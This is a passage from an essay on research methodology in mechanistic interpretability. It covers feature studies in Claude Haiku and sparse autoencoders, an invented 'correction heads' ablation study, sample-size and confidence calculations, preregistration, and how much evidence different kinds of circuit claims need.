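The plots also cover only one way of writing a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in ordinary text where the addition is implicit. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998. This shows that Haiku uses the feature outside arithmetic exercises. But they found these cases by looking at texts where the feature was active, so they can't say how often Haiku uses it when a text calls for addition. They also did not establish how Haiku recognizes that it should add.

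### Three prompts and translated paragraphs

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were similar. Features for smallness and opposites, which respond in many languages, combined with features for the language of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, though this required several times the features' normal strength.

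Three versions of one sentence say little about how much Haiku shares between languages in general. The researchers therefore took paragraphs on many subjects, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either

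They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active on almost any text. If two translations each activate 1,000 features and share 400, the overlap is 25% (400 / 1,600). That would be unimpressive if unrelated paragraphs overlapped by 20%.

Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Sharing was more common in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

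This is good evidence that the sharing extends beyond one sentence, but shared features may not affect the output in the same way in each language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups of the original graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The paragraph measure counts only whether features are active, not whether they influence the answer. A stronger test would swap features between randomly chosen translations and count how often the output changes as predicted.

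### Chosen features and typical ones

In an earlier example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and studied four features closely: those for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They acknowledged cherry-picking these features because a computer could easily check what each feature responded to. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active.

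To find out whether typical features were as clear, a member of the team scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw texts from 11 equal bands of activation, because the team thought its earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

The ratings made it much less likely that the four features were rare successes. But only one person rated the features, so the team couldn't measure whether raters agreed. The team had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. The ratings were a less demanding test than the close study, in which the researchers ablated features and looked for counterparts in a second model. The ratings therefore don't show how many typical features would pass those tests.

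In all three studies, the researchers intervened mainly on chosen examples and used an easier measurement on the larger set. To support a claim about how often a mechanism operates, they would have to repeat the intervention on randomly drawn inputs.

### An invented study of corrected dates

Suppose a team wants to know how an open language model handles corrections. Given "The meeting is on Tuesday. Sorry, I meant Thursday. So the meeting is on", the model answers "Thursday". The team measures the logit difference between "Thursday" and "Tuesday".

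The researchers first explore freely, tracing 60 prompts and making sense of 22. In the clearest case, three attention heads copy "Thursday" to the output, and ablating them makes the model answer "Tuesday". The researchers name them "correction heads". The only rule at this stage is to log every prompt, including those they can't make sense of. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar record of how many prompts researchers tried and whether early results shaped their hypotheses.

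The team then writes down the claim that when the writer of an email corrects a weekday once, ablating the three heads lowers the logit difference by at least 1 in at least 80% of cases. The population is 2,400 such emails from a public archive, with no more than one per sender. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends being this precise by stating each result as an average over a named set of inputs and a named set of interventions. Barez and colleagues propose a similar measure, the share of inputs on which an intervention has a large enough effect. Their formula counts effects in either direction, but only a fall should count here, because a rise would contradict the claim.

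The team also has to fix its analysis in advance, including the type of ablation, because such choices can change the conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven of them for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using only options from published work, and turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and main layers. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. Part of the disagreement was about size, but even circuits of equal size were assigned to different layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, but it is a good reason to name a main analysis and a few reasonable alternatives, then report whether they agree.

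Finally, the team writes down a prediction that tests its label. If the heads respond to corrections, ablating them should have little effect on emails that mention two days without correcting either.

The researchers now draw 200 of the 2,400 emails at random, leaving out any they used while exploring. Ablating the heads has the required effect in 146 of them, or 73%, with a 95% range of about 67% to 79%. Ablating three random heads has that effect in only six. The heads clearly matter, but the claim of at least 80% has failed.

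To find out why, the team inspects 20 emails chosen by a rule it wrote in advance: the five closest to the median effect, five random failures, and the five at each extreme. In the failures, the old day tends to come last, as in "Thursday, not Tuesday". A plot of all 200 effects has one peak near 0 and another near 3. The mean, about 2.2, describes very few emails. Sorting the emails by the order of the days explains most of this:

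| Order of the days | Emails | Ablation had the required effect |
|---|---|---|
| New day last | 150 | 138 (92%) |
| Old day last | 50 | 8 (16%) |

The heads turn out to matter just as much in emails without a correction. They copy the most recent day, so "correction heads" was the wrong name. The team missed this while exploring because the new day came last in all 22 prompts it could make sense of.

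Next, the researchers find a circuit for each group and run transfer tests, with a second sample from the same group as a control. If each circuit scores at least 0.80 on new emails from its own group and at most 0.30 on the other group, the model probably handles the two orders differently. But the researchers thought of this grouping only after seeing the results, so they need to test the new claim on another random draw from the remaining emails. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) similarly distinguishes planned tests from later ones, and describes one pattern as specific to a single dataset after checking it on a second.

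The published report should include the 60 prompts traced, the 22 that made sense, the size of the population, the 200 emails drawn, any exclusions and both failed predictions. It should also explain how the team chose each printed example. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a useful format, a ledger that marks every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. Readers need to know the number of attempts even when searching is part of the method. For example, *Query Circuits* (2025) found that a circuit from the original question may fail to reproduce the model's answer while one from a paraphrase succeeds, so it tries several circuits and keeps the best.

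### How many inputs are enough

Suppose ablation had worked on all of 30 random emails. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, the chance of seeing no failures would still be 5% (0.905^30). The most that 30 successes can rule out at 95% confidence is therefore a failure rate above about 10%. In general, if p is the highest rate still compatible with n inputs and no failures:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

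| Random inputs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

These figures assume that the team chose the sample size in advance. If the team checks the result after every ten emails and stops as soon as it looks good, it will claim success too often. Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results. The intervals also remain valid if researchers sample suspected failures more heavily, as long as they weight the results to correct for it.

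The figures also assume independent inputs. Prompts from one template share their wording, word order and any accidental clue, so if the mechanism works on one, it will probably work on the next. With m prompts from each template and a correlation of ρ between results from the same template, the effective number of independent inputs is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results for prompts from the same template have a correlation of only 0.1, then 1,000 prompts from one template give about as much information as 10 independent prompts, and a million give no more. Spreading the 1,000 prompts evenly over 100 templates gives as much information as about 526 independent prompts.

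The correlation depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found groups of templates whose circuits barely overlapped, but *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing new data did. Researchers therefore have to use several templates to learn how much the wording matters, and should calculate their margin of error by resampling whole templates rather than individual prompts.

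### Costs and objections

Manual inspection is slow. Ablating three heads on 200 emails might take a computer a few minutes, but tracing 20 emails by hand, at an hour or two each, would take 20 to 40 hours. Bricken and colleagues kept their sample small because scoring it was so laborious. It is therefore more practical to ablate the heads on every email and trace only a few, chosen by rule, though the team could then overlook a second mechanism that produces the same effect in the other 180 emails.

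Preregistration would discourage exploration if researchers had to commit to a plan at the start, but they can wait. The team that studied Haiku's rhymes expected to find improvisation, so an early plan would have tested the wrong mechanism. In the invented study, the researchers write a plan only once they have something to test, and they can still depart from it if they disclose the change. A plan can also make an unwelcome result more credible. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a preregistered study, reported the opposite of the result it was designed to support.

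However, preregistration offers less protection here than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years, but researchers can run an experiment on a model in minutes and write the "prediction" afterwards, and the date on the plan won't show whether they had already seen the results. It would be safer to have another group draw the inputs after the plan is public, or to use emails written after that.

Automated labelling saves a lot of work, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. Barez and colleagues warn that a single labelling model can repeat the same error across every feature it examines. They suggest that experts review a random sample, such as 5%, without knowing which labels the automated checks flagged.

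Such a review measures the overall error rate well but can miss a small cluster of errors. Suppose a model labels 4,000 features and gets all 40 date features wrong. A 5% review would include two of them on average and would have a 13% chance of including none (0.95^40). Running the same labelling model again might repeat the mistake. People should therefore check every label that a conclusion depends on. In the study of corrected dates, that would include every label about days or corrections.

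### Matching the effort to the claim

A team that claims only that three heads copy "Thursday" in one email needs the ablation and a comparison with other heads, but it doesn't need 200 emails. If it chose the email because the ablation worked so well, it also needs a separate test. The invented team could have published this claim after exploring, and it would have been correct about the email, although the name was wrong.

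A prevalence claim needs the random sample, and the size of that sample depends on the precision required. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 50 emails and about 6 with 200. The smaller sample may be enough to decide whether a mechanism is worth studying further.

The standard should be higher if other people will rely on the result. Mahale considers using circuits as evidence in the technical documents that European law requires for high-risk AI systems. He proposes accepting such evidence only if at least 80% of reasonable analyses reach the same conclusion, or more under stricter versions of the rule. In his study, 41% reached the most common conclusion.

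Claiming that a mechanism is absent requires the most evidence. Suppose a bank wants assurance that a model never uses an applicant's nationality when it assesses a loan. To show with 95% confidence that the model uses nationality in fewer than 1 in 100,000 applications, researchers would need about 300,000 random applications with no cases. If their test detects only half of the cases, they would need twice as many applications. They can estimate how much the test misses by training some models to use nationality and checking how often the test detects it, though a mechanism that arises naturally may be harder to find than a planted one. Random sampling also gives little protection against applicants who keep changing their wording until they find a rare input that triggers the mechanism.
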